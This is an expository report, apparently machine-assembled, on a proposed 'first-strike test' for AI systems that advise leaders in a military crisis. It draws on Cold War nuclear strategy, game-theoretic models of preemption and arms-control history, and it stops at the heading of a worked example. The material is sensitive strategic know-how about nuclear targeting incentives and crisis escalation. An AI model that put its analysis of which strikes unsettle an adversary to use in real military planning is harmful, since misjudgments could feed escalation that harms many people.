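# Using first-strike incentives to flag dangerous AI advice in a military crisis

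## What the test flags and where the idea comes from

The first-strike test is a proposed safety rule for decision-support systems that advise commanders and heads of government in a military crisis. These systems assess the situation or propose and rank options, and a human decides. Under the test, the software puts a warning flag on any option that would give the adversary a stronger reason to strike first, however small the action. The human can still choose a flagged option. The criterion comes from nuclear strategy, where analysts have used it since the 1950s to work out which bombers and missiles make war more likely.

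Suppose an AI adviser offers a president two options in a border crisis. One is a heavy air and artillery attack on an army brigade of several thousand soldiers in the disputed area. The other is a strike with a few conventional missiles on two early-warning radars far behind the front, staffed by a few dozen technicians. The first-strike test flags the radar strike. The obvious alternative, a size test that judges options by their immediate scale, meaning casualties, weapon type and level of force, flags only the brigade attack.

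The two radars detect incoming missiles and give the adversary's government the few minutes it needs to launch its own weapons before an attack destroys them on the ground. Without the radars, its leaders can no longer count on seeing an attack in time, so they are less confident that weapons they hold back tonight will survive until tomorrow. They will also wonder whether someone disabled the radars to prepare for an attack. The brigade attack would kill far more people, but it would leave the adversary's missiles, submarines and command links intact.

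The radar strike can have this effect even if the attacker has no nuclear plans and only wants a clear path for its aircraft, because many sensors serve both conventional and nuclear forces. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that an attack on such a system, meant to weaken conventional forces, could look like an attempt to weaken nuclear ones, especially early in a war. The argument is based on how the systems work, not on an actual case of such a misreading.

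Both verdicts depend on the circumstances. A state's first-strike incentive is how much better off it expects to be if it strikes first than if it waits, given the chance that it will be struck. A big enough ground attack can make an adversary think that chance has risen, and if the brigade guards mobile missile launchers, both rules would flag the attack on it. The radar strike would trouble an adversary less if most of its warheads were on submarines at sea. Whoever applies the first-strike test therefore has to know something about the adversary's forces and guess at its fears, and can't just work from a list of forbidden targets.

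### The terms

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or cripple the other side's ability to strike back. Firing the opening shot of a war is not a first strike in this sense unless the shot is aimed at the other side's retaliatory forces. A state preempts when it strikes because it believes the other side is about to strike. It attacks preventively when it strikes because it expects to be weaker later, though it doesn't think an attack is imminent.

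American officials in the early Cold War distinguished preemption from preventive war, as Michael Gerson recounts in the opening chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a collection from the US Army War College. NSC-68, the National Security Council's 1950 policy paper, rejected preventive war as unacceptable to Americans. The war plans did include preemption, and President Eisenhower told a group of congressmen that they would impeach him if he waited for them before acting. The first-strike test fits preemption best. An oil embargo that threatened the adversary with years of decline might tempt it to launch a preventive attack, but the test would not flag advice to impose the embargo unless the analyst counted that decline as a loss from waiting.

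Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the pressure to fire weapons early because an attack may destroy them or cut them off from command if their owner waits. Eisenhower described it when he spoke of his bombers. They could be recalled once in the air, but a force left waiting was at risk because "if it stayed on the ground it might never get off". A survivable force, meaning weapons and command links that could still retaliate after an attack, removes this pressure.

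Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side, even in a severe crisis, would gain enough from striking first to want to do so. Hermann, writing on Soviet-American relations, argued that different things can restrain each side, since a defence that would frustrate an attack can work as well as a threat of reprisal, but that stability collapses if only one side is restrained.

"Strategic stability" is a broader and vaguer term. In its narrowest common use, it means crisis stability plus a peacetime condition, that there are no incentives to build more nuclear weapons. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from a Russian think tank, takes these two conditions as its baseline, and so does Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. Other writers and governments use the term to mean that nuclear powers are not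 fighting each other, or that the international climate does not favour war. This vagueness is useful to diplomats. For example, when the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they committed to strategic stability in the preamble of a joint text without defining it. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the numbered points cover United Nations reform, petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court before nuclear war.

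A programmer could not turn an instruction to "protect strategic stability" into a rule. With crisis stability, the programmer can at least ask a definite question about an option, which is whether it makes striking first more attractive to the other side than before.

### Bombers on the ground

The idea grew out of an American fear of another Pearl Harbor. In 1946, Bernard Brodie, in *The Absolute Weapon*, described atomic bombs as a threat to cities and thought that no victory would be worth the reprisal. William Borden, in *There Will Be No Time*, published the same year, instead expected a war between air bases, which one side would win by destroying the other's atomic forces, preferably by surprise. Borden had identified the danger of a surprise attack on atomic forces, and Brodie had identified the main remedy, the threat of reprisal, but strategists took more than a decade to combine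 the two ideas.

American officials worried about surprise attack before the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 25, yet Gerson finds that official papers from those years are full of concern about surprise attack. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, Albert Wohlstetter led a study that showed why. In a crisis, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, planned to fly them to Europe, refuel and arm them there, and send them on to their targets. Many of the European bases were within Soviet reach, and crews parked the aircraft close together beside the fuel tanks. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent overseas. The deployment itself would have killed nobody, but the first-strike test would have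 flagged it because it put the bombers where a Soviet first strike could destroy most of them.

Protecting the bombers would take years and a great deal of money. In the meantime, the government planned to launch them on good warning of a Soviet attack, before the bombs arrived.

This became a theory of stability when analysts considered that Soviet planners might reason the same way. If vulnerable American bombers created pressure to launch early, so did vulnerable Soviet bombers, and each side had reason to fear that the other would launch early. Brodie made this argument in 1954, and so did Wohlstetter and his colleague Fred Hoffman, but few people read it. It reached more people through preparations for a conference on surprise attack, which American and Soviet experts held in Geneva in November 1958. The conference failed within six weeks because the Americans wanted a technical discussion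 of inspections, while the Soviet delegation wanted to talk about foreign troops in Europe and nuclear weapons in Germany. But by then an American working group had tied "stability" to the vulnerability of retaliatory forces in general, including Soviet ones, and Wohlstetter had circulated a draft of "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked with RAND, took the argument furthest. In one 1958 paper he built a formal model of mutual fear. In another, "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", he called a weapon good if it could hurt people but not damage the other side's strategic forces, and bad if it gave an advantage to whoever shot first. By this standard an inaccurate missile that can only hit a city is better than an accurate one that can hit a silo, which is nearly the reverse of the size test.

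A secure force, one that would survive an attack, calms the other side as well as its owner. Schelling (1960) explained why in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. In a crisis, a frightened government weighs the war it would start by attacking against the worse war it would face if its adversary struck first, and considers how likely that worse war seems. If its weapons would survive an attack, it can wait for better evidence when an alarm sounds. Its adversary knows this, expects less haste from it, and can wait too. By contrast, Schelling pointed out, making an adversary fear a first strike gives it no reason to hold back and can make striking quickly seem the cautious course.

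In the same essay, Schelling treated warning and survivability as partial substitutes, because a country can retaliate either by launching before an attack lands or by owning weapons that survive it. But the two lead to very different behaviour. A country that must launch within fifteen minutes has to choose at every alarm between risking a war by mistake and risking the loss of its force. A radar strike therefore does the most harm to an adversary that has spent its money on warning, and that kind of adversary was already the most nervous.

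Gerson acknowledges that American strategists had almost no evidence of how Soviet leaders thought about vulnerability. They assumed that the other side would reason as they did, and as of 2013 the relevant Soviet archives were still closed. Some public statements fit the assumption. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested against American flights of armed bombers over the Arctic and described how two air fleets, each sent up on a false radar alarm, might meet and conclude that the war had begun. His protest was partly propaganda, but it made recognisably the same argument. In *The Strategic Stability Dialogue*, Payne and Dodge (2021) object to how confidently analysts relied on this assumption to sort whole types of forces into stabilizing and destabilizing. That sorting may fail with an opponent who does not think like an American strategist, and the first-strike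 test has the same problem.

### How governments judged weapons

The United States applied the criterion to its own nuclear forces, as Schelling describes in his foreword to the volume by Colby and Gerson. The Air Force kept part of the bomber fleet in the air at all times. It replaced the Atlas and Titan missiles, whose fuelling could take longer than a Soviet missile's flight, with the solid-fuelled Minuteman in hardened silos, and the Navy put Polaris missiles on submarines. When senators questioned Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, about being pleased that the Soviet Union was making its own missiles invulnerable, he replied that Soviet leaders could not think of attacking unless they thought they were vulnerable.

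Even defences could fail the test. Nobody expected a missile shield to stop a full first strike, but it might stop the weakened retaliation of a force that had already been hit, so having a shield made striking first more attractive. This reasoning was behind the American-Soviet treaty that restricted missile defences.

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's chief, argued in the 1950s that leaders with missiles in known locations would face a dilemma at each ambiguous alarm, and that submarines would give them time to think. The argument is sound, but it also served the Navy's interests, since the Navy was competing with the Air Force for money at the time.

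The plainest official statement of the criterion is the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* of 1 June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). In it, the two governments said that the arms talks following the START treaty, then near completion, would seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and balance offensive against defensive arms. They also agreed to reduce the concentration of warheads on each missile or bomber and to give priority to highly survivable systems, and they singled out heavy missiles and land-based missiles with several warheads. Missiles with several warheads create an incentive to strike first because an attacker that uses two warheads to destroy a silo missile carrying ten comes out eight ahead, provided that it shoots first. If the missile carries only one warhead, the same attack leaves the attacker one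 warhead worse off.

The presidents signed START in 1991. START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the weapons that the 1990 text had singled out. It never took effect, and Russia withdrew from it in 2002, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Within those limits, each side could choose its own mix of silos, submarines and bombers, so the treaty made forces more predictable without ruling out the kinds that give an enemy an incentive to strike first.

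New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's numerical limits for one more year, without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that the idea sounded good, but the United States gave no formal answer. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty's expiration left the two countries with no legally binding limits on deploying strategic weapons, and that the United States wants a new treaty instead.

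The Shenzhen summit of November 2026 did not fill the gap. The three presidents repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Kang notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they announced no concrete agreement on arms control. China has more than 600 warheads by Kang's figures, and it wants the United States and Russia, which have over 5,000 each, to cut deeply before it accepts any limits. Xi did propose a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis.

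The inspections stopped well before the treaty ended, first because of the pandemic in 2020 and then after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Losing them matters more than losing the treaty's limits for estimating how safe an adversary feels, because that depends on how much of its force would survive an attack. Each side now has to work that out from its own intelligence.

### From forces to single moves

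All of these decisions were about which missile to build, how many warheads to put on it, or where to base it. Officials made them over years and could sort weapons by type. The first-strike test applies to a single move in the middle of a crisis, and it has to account for how alarmed one particular adversary is by then.

Strategists' examples show how hard it is to judge whether a military move makes war more likely. CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, observes that military preparations which seem routine to the side making them can work against the diplomacy meant to prevent the war. Schelling considered whether keeping armed bombers in the air provokes the adversary. He allowed that it may cause more accidents and set off false alarms on the other side. But a government with bombers safely in the air is under less pressure to act on a doubtful warning, and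 its adversary can take comfort from that. The same order therefore both raises and lowers the risk, and the net result depends on which effect the adversary notices. Standing down is also hard, because when both sides are on extraordinary alert, the first to relax exposes itself to attack. Schelling therefore wanted them to work out in advance how they might relax together.

He was writing about presidents and generals with human advisers. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a further problem with AI systems. Nuclear crises are so rare that developers have few real cases to train a system on, and they may have to make up the shortage with data from simulations and wargames, which can lead the system to wrong predictions. An AI adviser that applied the first-strike test would have to estimate the adversary's fear from the same limited data.

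## Formal models: how fear of attack becomes a reason to attack

To estimate an adversary's fear, an analyst needs an account of how fear leads a government to attack. Game theorists have modeled this since 1958, and analysts can use their models to apply the first-strike test by calculation. The models come from economics and strategic studies, and none includes a machine adviser. Their results follow from assumptions about what governments want and know, so they show what could happen in a crisis but not how often it does.

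### Schelling's burglar

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and either may fire in self-defence. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) uses this scene to represent two nuclear powers that would both rather stay at peace. Each has a small temptation to attack by surprise, too small to cause a war by itself. Fear of the other side's temptation adds to that temptation, and fear of the other side's fear seems to add more. Schelling asked whether this could trap two rational governments that understood their situation, or only confused and frightened ones.

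The paper became a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he tries several models. He begins with a list of probabilities: the chance that the other side simply wants war, the chance that it thinks we want war, the chance that it thinks we think it wants war, and so on. He gives this up because each probability is a separate guess, unconnected to the others, and a government would run out of information or patience after the first few.

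He then allowed only one source of doubt about each side. The payoffs were:

| | Other side waits | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides, and he assumed that both will choose it if they recognize this. But each side also has some fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality, misjudged payoffs or an accident, and both sides know both chances.

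If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by accident, deciding to wait is worth 0.64 and deciding to attack is worth 0.4, so neither side attacks on purpose. If one side's chance rises to 80 percent while the other's stays at 20, waiting is worth −0.14 to the steadier side and attacking is worth 0.1, so it attacks. The erratic side would still prefer to wait if its opponent did, but it can predict the attack, so it attacks too, and both end up with 0.

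The outcome changes suddenly at 50 percent. Just below that point, the steadier side has an expected payoff of 0.25 and the erratic side 0.55, while just above it both get nothing. Up to that point, knowing about the other side's fear adds nothing to the original risk of an accident, but beyond it war is certain. Schelling got the same result when he let the sides move in turn. Either the side with the first turn attacked at once, or neither side attacked deliberately. The gradual build-up of fear he had set out to explain did not appear.

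In a variant of this model, the erratic side's chance is 60 percent. The steadier side then does slightly better by attacking, and both again end up with 0. But if the steadier side could not achieve surprise, attacking would be worth nothing to it and waiting would be worth 0.08, so it would wait. Its opponent would know that, and both would be better off. A government can therefore gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise its enemy, or by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. This bears directly on the first-strike test because an option that makes surprise easier can hurt the side that chooses it.

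### How alarms make fear grow

Schelling found models in which fear builds up by degrees. If a householder facing a burglar shoots out of nerves, his chance of shooting rises with his fright. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous, which frightens the householder further. But neither man is deciding anything, so this doesn't show that rational players can be caught in such a spiral. A model of a government that decides by vote comes closer to showing this. Its members may be willing to attack at different levels of danger, and chance may determine who is present for the vote, so the probability of a majority for attack rises smoothly with the threat.

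His best answer was an imperfect warning system, for which someone has to decide how much evidence counts as an incoming attack. Under a strict standard, the operators may miss a real bomber, while under a loose one they may launch after mistaking a seagull for a bomber. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely has good reason to loosen its standard, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. This puts the other side in more danger, so it loosens its standard too.

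Whether this process settles depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose something raises one side's risk of a mistaken attack by one percentage point. If each rise in one side's risk raises the other's by half as much, the first side's risk ends up 1.33 points higher. If each rise raises the other's risk by nine-tenths as much, the first side's risk ends up more than 5 points higher. If each side fully matches the other's rise, the process doesn't settle.

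So fear of attack can lead governments to attack even if all of them want peace and respond sensibly to the evidence. Even when the process settles, both sides would be safer with stricter standards for launching an attack. Schelling showed that two equally trustworthy sides, if they could only agree on identical warning systems, would do best with none at all. An agreement merely to tighten standards would be hard to enforce, because a standard is a rule for future decisions that the other side can't inspect. He allowed for exceptions. A government may tighten its standard if the enemy becomes both more dangerous and harder to surprise, and some improvements in warning technology can leave both sides with more false alarms.

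### The strike threshold

Schelling's footnotes contain a general condition for when a rational side attacks, and the first-strike test needs that condition. Take the adversary's point of view, and give it four payoffs:

| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary waits | W | S |
| Adversary strikes | F | B |

W is the value of continued peace, F the value of striking first against a side that was waiting, B the value of both striking at once, and S the value of holding back while the other side strikes. Let q be the probability that the adversary assigns to an attack on itself. Its expected payoffs are:

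Waiting: (1 − q)W + qS

Striking: (1 − q)F + qB

Subtract one from the other, and striking is better when

q(B − S) > (1 − q)(W − F).

The difference B − S is what the adversary saves by striking if an attack really was coming. The difference W − F is what it throws away if no attack was coming. Solving for q gives the strike threshold, the probability of attack above which the adversary does better to strike first:

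q* = (W − F) / ((W − F) + (B − S))

Schelling wrote the same condition as odds, dividing the loss from wrongly attacking by the loss from wrongly waiting. His payoffs give 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), the 50 percent limit in his example.

Here are two cases with invented numbers. In both, peace is worth 0 and holding back while the other side strikes is worth −100. In the first case, both sides' forces are fairly well protected. In the second, they are more vulnerable, so striking first destroys more of the weapons the other side would use to retaliate, and even a simultaneous exchange goes better than in the first case.

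| | W | F | B | S | q* | Waiting, at q = 0.4 | Striking, at q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected forces | 0 | −40 | −70 | −100 | 0.57 | −40 | −52 |
| Vulnerable forces | 0 | −20 | −50 | −100 | 0.29 | −40 | −32 |

At a 40 percent chance of attack, the adversary waits in the first case and strikes in the second. It is no more hostile in the second case, and its estimate of the danger is the same. The difference is that striking when no attack was coming would hurt it less, and waiting when one was coming would hurt it more. This gives it a reason to start a war even though both of the wars it is choosing between would be disasters.

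If being struck first is no worse than striking at the same moment, then B equals S and the threshold is (W − F) / (W − F), or 1. A side that is less than certain of being attacked then does better by waiting. A side is close to this position if its force would survive any attack and retaliate just as heavily, or if it believes every nuclear war would be equally ruinous whoever began it. At the other extreme, if F is higher than W, the adversary prefers a successful surprise attack to peace and will strike even if it feels perfectly safe. Only the threat of retaliation can prevent that attack.

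The formula depends only on the ratio between W − F and B − S, so an analyst can use it without putting an absolute value on nuclear war. But estimating that ratio still means comparing several kinds of nuclear war as the adversary sees them, and nobody has any experience of such wars. Choosing −70 or −50 for a simultaneous exchange is a judgment, and it changes the answer a great deal.

### When neither side knows the other's threshold

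In Schelling's model, both sides can see the important numbers. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the theory, describes what can happen when they can't. In its model, two states share a territory, and each decides whether to attack. A state that attacks alone has a better chance of winning. Each state has its own cost of attacking, which the other can't observe. A few have a cost so low that they attack whatever they expect the other to do. The rest are "security-seekers", who prefer peace but would rather attack than wait to be attacked.

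Aggressors can cause a war even if the chance of meeting one is close to zero. The security-seekers with the lowest costs attack because they might be facing an aggressor. Those with slightly higher costs now have two kinds of opponent to fear, so they attack too, and so on up the range of costs until every type attacks and war is certain. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap.

Suppose the other side could be any one of 100 equally likely governments. Five would attack regardless, and the other 95 are security-seekers with strike thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 0.98. A 5 percent chance of attack is enough to make the most nervous security-seekers strike first, which raises the chance to about 10 percent. That leads more of them to strike, raising the chance to about 15 percent, then 19, and so on up to 100. Now suppose that 5 would still attack regardless, but 25 would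 never strike first, perhaps because their forces would survive an attack, and the remaining 70 have thresholds spread as before. The chance of attack then climbs from 5 percent to about 17.5 percent and stops there.

Baliga and Sjöström's result needs two strong assumptions, that uncertainty is spread widely enough and that no government would refuse to strike first. The second example shows how much depends on the last assumption. This is a good argument for survivable forces, because they create governments that would refuse to strike first even when they fear an attack. It also gives some support to the first-strike test, because an option that turns such a government into a nervous one removes part of what prevents the trap.

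Baliga and Sjöström also show how states might avoid attacking each other out of fear. If a state must mobilize before it can attack, and everyone can see whether it has, then a state that does not mobilize shows that it will not attack. When aggressors are rare enough, the most war-averse states risk staying unmobilized, and there is peace whenever two security-seekers meet and at least one of them has not mobilized. If both mobilize, even for defence, each becomes more suspicious of the other and both attack. In this model, an order to mobilize can therefore decide whether there is a war, even if the order itself kills nobody. Under some conditions, exchanging friendly messages also lets the most war-averse states trust each other, although a real aggressor will send a friendly message too and then attack.

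Even tiny uncertainty can matter. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, distinguish two motives for attack. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, which is F − W in the notation above. The preemptive motive is the gain from not waiting to be attacked by an aggressive one, B − S. If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can hold as long as F is no higher than W. They then let each side see the value of peace with a very small private error. A state that finds peace barely worth keeping must now consider that the other side may have judged it slightly less valuable and be about to attack. Near that point, the chance of this is about one half, however small the errors become.

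For two similar states, peace then survives only if W − F is greater than B − S, or equivalently, if the strike threshold is above one half. The state with protected forces meets this condition because its threshold is 0.57. The state with vulnerable forces has a threshold of 0.29, so war is the only outcome that survives the small errors.

If the two states differ, the condition for peace is that the product of their two values of W − F is greater than the product of their two values of B − S. For two states with protected forces, these products are 40 × 40 = 1,600 and 30 × 30 = 900, so peace holds. Suppose that an attack on one state's warning radars lowers its S from −100 to −130. Its B − S rises to 60, the second product becomes 60 × 30 = 1,800, and peace fails, although the other state's position hasn't changed. If the other state's forces had been safer, so that its B − S was only 10,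 the second product would have been 600 and peace would have held. Whether a strike breaks the peace therefore depends partly on how exposed the striker's own forces are. The first-strike test measures the adversary's incentive, and an analyst who ignored the safety of the home side's forces would miss half of this calculation.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel also find that more weapons don't always make attack less attractive. When both sides add weapons, war becomes worse for the attacker, which reduces the predatory motive. But war may become even worse for the victim of a surprise attack, which increases the preemptive motive. In their model, extremely destructive weapons deter war, but weapons of intermediate power can cause it. Unequal strength sometimes helps prevent war, since a much stronger state has little to fear from waiting and a much weaker one has little to gain from going first.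 But the weaker state must keep enough weapons to make an attack on it unattractive.

### Misread moves

In a crisis, the moves that alarm an adversary are often ones it has misunderstood. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) begins with a game in which each side may be normal or "bad", and a bad side always takes the hostile action. A normal side acts peacefully only if it thinks the probability that its opponent is bad is below a cutoff. The paper sets the value of peace to 1 and of mutual hostility to 0, which makes this cutoff the same as the strike threshold, written in different notation. Peace requires both sides' estimates to be below the cutoff. If one government is known to be normal but distrusts the other too much, it will attack first, and the other, knowing this, will attack too.

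In the next version of the model, one side moves first, and the other may mistake a peaceful move for a hostile one. Suppose the second side thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the first is bad. A bad side's move always looks hostile, and a normal side's peaceful move looks hostile 10 percent of the time. If the second side sees what looks like a hostile move, the probability that it faces a bad side rises from 10 percent to about 53 percent by Bayes' rule. If its forces are protected, its threshold for attacking is 57 percent, so it holds back. If its forces are vulnerable, the threshold is 29 percent, so it attacks, even if the first side's move was peaceful.

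One misunderstanding leads to war if the threshold for attacking is low, but not if it is high. The vulnerability may have been someone's decision, even though the misreading was not.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that letting the sides move in turn can make peace easier, because a side that acts peacefully can expect a peaceful reply if the other side is normal and reads the move correctly. This holds when the first side to move is no more distrustful than the second and the chance of misreading is small, which means below 30 percent for the payoffs in both cases above. Above 30 percent, acting peacefully is a worse bet for the first side than it would be if both sides moved together.

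If two normal governments meet repeatedly and both know about each misreading, they eventually recognise each other as normal and settle into peace. If the misreadings are private, a government sees hostility that it doesn't know it provoked, and a single error can lead to a long conflict, a permanent one, or alternating periods of conflict and peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that such conflicts can be fairly likely even when misreadings are very rare. This part of their work assumes extremely short-sighted players, which keeps the mathematics manageable but probably leaves out some of the patience that real governments show.

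### Bargains, and a way out

In the models above, governments cannot settle their dispute. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the fact that war harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose that two equally strong states dispute a territory worth 1, and that each would suffer losses worth 0.2 in a war. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each, so any division that gives each state between 0.3 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

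If striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, attacking first is worth 0.4 to either state, and only divisions between 0.4 and 0.6 will satisfy both. At 70 percent, the range shrinks to a single point, and beyond that no settlement is safe from attack. According to *Chapter 3 Bargaining (Week 3 & 4)*, a set of course notes on Fearon's article, Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are usually large enough to make attack the best choice whatever the other side does, and thought that they matter mostly by narrowing the range. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* similarly argues that the range disappears only when the advantage is greater than the costs of war, which is rare, but that a smaller advantage still leaves less room for a deal and so can contribute to wars that begin for other reasons.

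A narrow range is dangerous because neither side knows exactly where it lies. In Fearon's model, a state that is unsure how much its rival will tolerate will often demand a bit too much and accept some risk of war. Asking the rival doesn't solve the problem, since the rival gains by exaggerating its willingness to fight. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, but German leaders, who had expected bluster from St Petersburg, largely discounted the warning. States also conceal their weaknesses and any plans for a first strike. The payoffs in the strike threshold are therefore hard to estimate, because the adversary has strong reasons to hide them.

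Fearon's argument gives some support to a test that flags small increases in first-strike incentives. An option that narrows the range of deals both sides can accept makes the crisis harder to end, even if an adversary who was very unlikely to strike becomes only slightly more likely to do so.

Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, argues that the usual reasoning about crisis stability focuses too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several interacting factors. He accepts that a preemptive strike may seem the least of several evils, but he constructs games that are completely stable even though both sides have a first-strike advantage, and he derives four general conditions that guarantee such stability.

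The simple formula leaves out the possibility of backing down. At a 40 percent chance of attack, the state with vulnerable forces values waiting at −40 and striking at −32. If it could end the crisis by a humiliating concession worth −25, it would concede, even though its threshold is still 0.29 and it still prefers striking to waiting. An option that ruled out conceding, for instance by making it politically impossible, could cause a war without changing the threshold. A test that compared only striking and waiting would miss this danger.

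### Crises in which fear restrains

The report has so far assumed that fear makes an adversary more likely to attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, examine when that is true. In their model, each of two states can challenge the other by moving its army into disputed territory. If only one challenges, the other must concede or fight, and if both challenge, they go to war. When the losses from war are small and the first mover has a large advantage, each state challenges because it expects a challenge. When the losses are very large, the game resembles chicken. A state then challenges because it expects the other to give way, so more fear makes it more cautious.

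This difference matters for the first-strike test because a warning against frightening the adversary is good advice in the first kind of crisis but may be bad advice in the second. Baliga and Sjöström regard the Cold War as a series of games of chicken. Challenges can even become more common when war would be more destructive, because each side knows that the other will concede more to avoid fighting.

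Baliga and Sjöström limit the result. It depends on a peaceful state always being able to avoid the risk of war by conceding. If the danger is a surprise attack that leads automatically to war, a high cost of war and a large first-mover advantage can again produce a game in which fear leads to attack. A nuclear crisis may involve both dangers, with states facing territorial challenges while also worrying about the safety of their missiles. In the 2017 draft of the same paper, they remark that nuclear weapons give the first mover little advantage when the other side can retaliate after being hit. In that case, the strike threshold is close to 1 and the first-strike test, correctly applied, would produce few flags.

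### Payoffs and beliefs

With the same four payoffs, the adversary's first-strike incentive, the expected value of striking minus the expected value of waiting, is

q(B − S) − (1 − q)(W − F).

A move by the other side can change this number by changing the payoffs, the adversary's estimate q, or both. Destroying warning radars makes waiting more dangerous, so S falls. Withdrawing embassy staff moves no weapons but may raise q by convincing the adversary that an attack is coming. The payoffs and q depend on what the adversary perceives, so a hidden intrusion into its command network doesn't make it more eager to strike until it finds the intrusion. The discovery may then change the payoffs and q at the same time.

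With protected forces and a 40 percent chance of attack, the incentive is −12 and the adversary waits. If only S drops, from −100 to −130, the incentive rises by 12, to 0. If only q rises, from 40 to 50 percent, the incentive rises by 7, to −5. Neither change alone makes striking better than waiting. Together they raise the incentive by 22, to +10, which is more than the sum of the separate effects because the drop in S counts for more when the adversary thinks an attack is likelier. An adviser that checked an option's effects on forces and perceptions separately could find each acceptable and still recommend an option that gives the adversary reason to strike first.

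In a calm period, when the adversary puts the chance of attack at 5 percent, the same fall in S raises the incentive only from −36.5 to −35. The first-strike test as stated flags the option both times, because the incentive rises each time. Unless the flag also includes estimates of the size of the increase and of how close the adversary already is to its threshold for striking, a commander will see the same warning for a rise of 1.5 in a quiet month as for a rise of 22 that makes striking the adversary's better choice.

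## Force calculations and models of a leader's reasoning

In the formal models, the theorist chose the payoffs. To score an option in a real crisis, an analyst would need payoffs based on actual weapons and some idea of how an actual leader would see them. Two groups at RAND worked on these problems in the late 1980s. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and his colleagues counted weapons and computed what each superpower would lose by going first or second. Paul Davis modeled how a leader might talk himself into an attack. Kent's group was judging whole arsenals in peacetime, so its method wasn't meant for scoring a single move in a crisis. Davis's work is closer to the idea of flagging dangerous advice.

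### Counting what survives

An exchange calculation simulates a nuclear war in two moves. One side attacks, the other retaliates with whatever it has left, and the analyst adds up the damage. The analyst then repeats the simulation with the order reversed. If a country fares much better by attacking first, it has a reason to do so in a crisis. In *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, Chrzanowski (1991), who had worked on such calculations at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called the simulations very crude and the research around them a cottage industry.

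In *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008, Kent recalls being bothered by the standard American calculation, which compared the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked with the damage it would suffer if it did nothing, which was zero. Because a modest number of American weapons could do terrible damage, attacking always looked worse than doing nothing. Kent thought that a Soviet leader in a crisis would instead compare attacking with waiting, which might mean absorbing an American attack. The expected damage from waiting was therefore the damage from going second multiplied by the probability that the United States would strike first. American leaders would make the same comparison. Schelling had already modeled this mutual fear, and Kent credited him with the idea.

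Call the cost of striking first C1 and the cost of going second C2, with q again the estimated probability of being attacked. On Kent's reasoning, striking first is the cheaper course when

C1 < q × C2, or q > C1 / C2.

The ratio C1/C2 is therefore a strike threshold. The formula for q* reduces to this ratio in the simplest case, where peace brings no losses and a first strike brings the same losses whether or not an attack was coming.

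Kent and David Thaler developed this comparison into a way of scoring arsenals in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), where they define stability by whether either superpower sees the other as having a motive to strike. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, a paper from the Los Alamos laboratory, writes out the equations for an index of this kind. One side's index is the ratio of its two costs:

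I = C1 / C2

The composite index multiplies the two sides' ratios, with a prime marking the other side:

I × I′ = (C1 / C2) × (C1′ / C2′)

A value of 1 for one side means that it has nothing to gain from striking first. Below 1, it would lose less by striking first, and the incentive grows as the number falls. Above 1, it would lose less by waiting, even if it were sure of being attacked. The composite is convenient for comparing arsenals but can mislead anyone applying the first-strike test, because a composite of 0.4 could mean that both sides have a moderate incentive to strike first or that one side has none and the other has a very strong one. The test concerns the adversary, so the analyst should look at the adversary's own ratio.

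### A worked example

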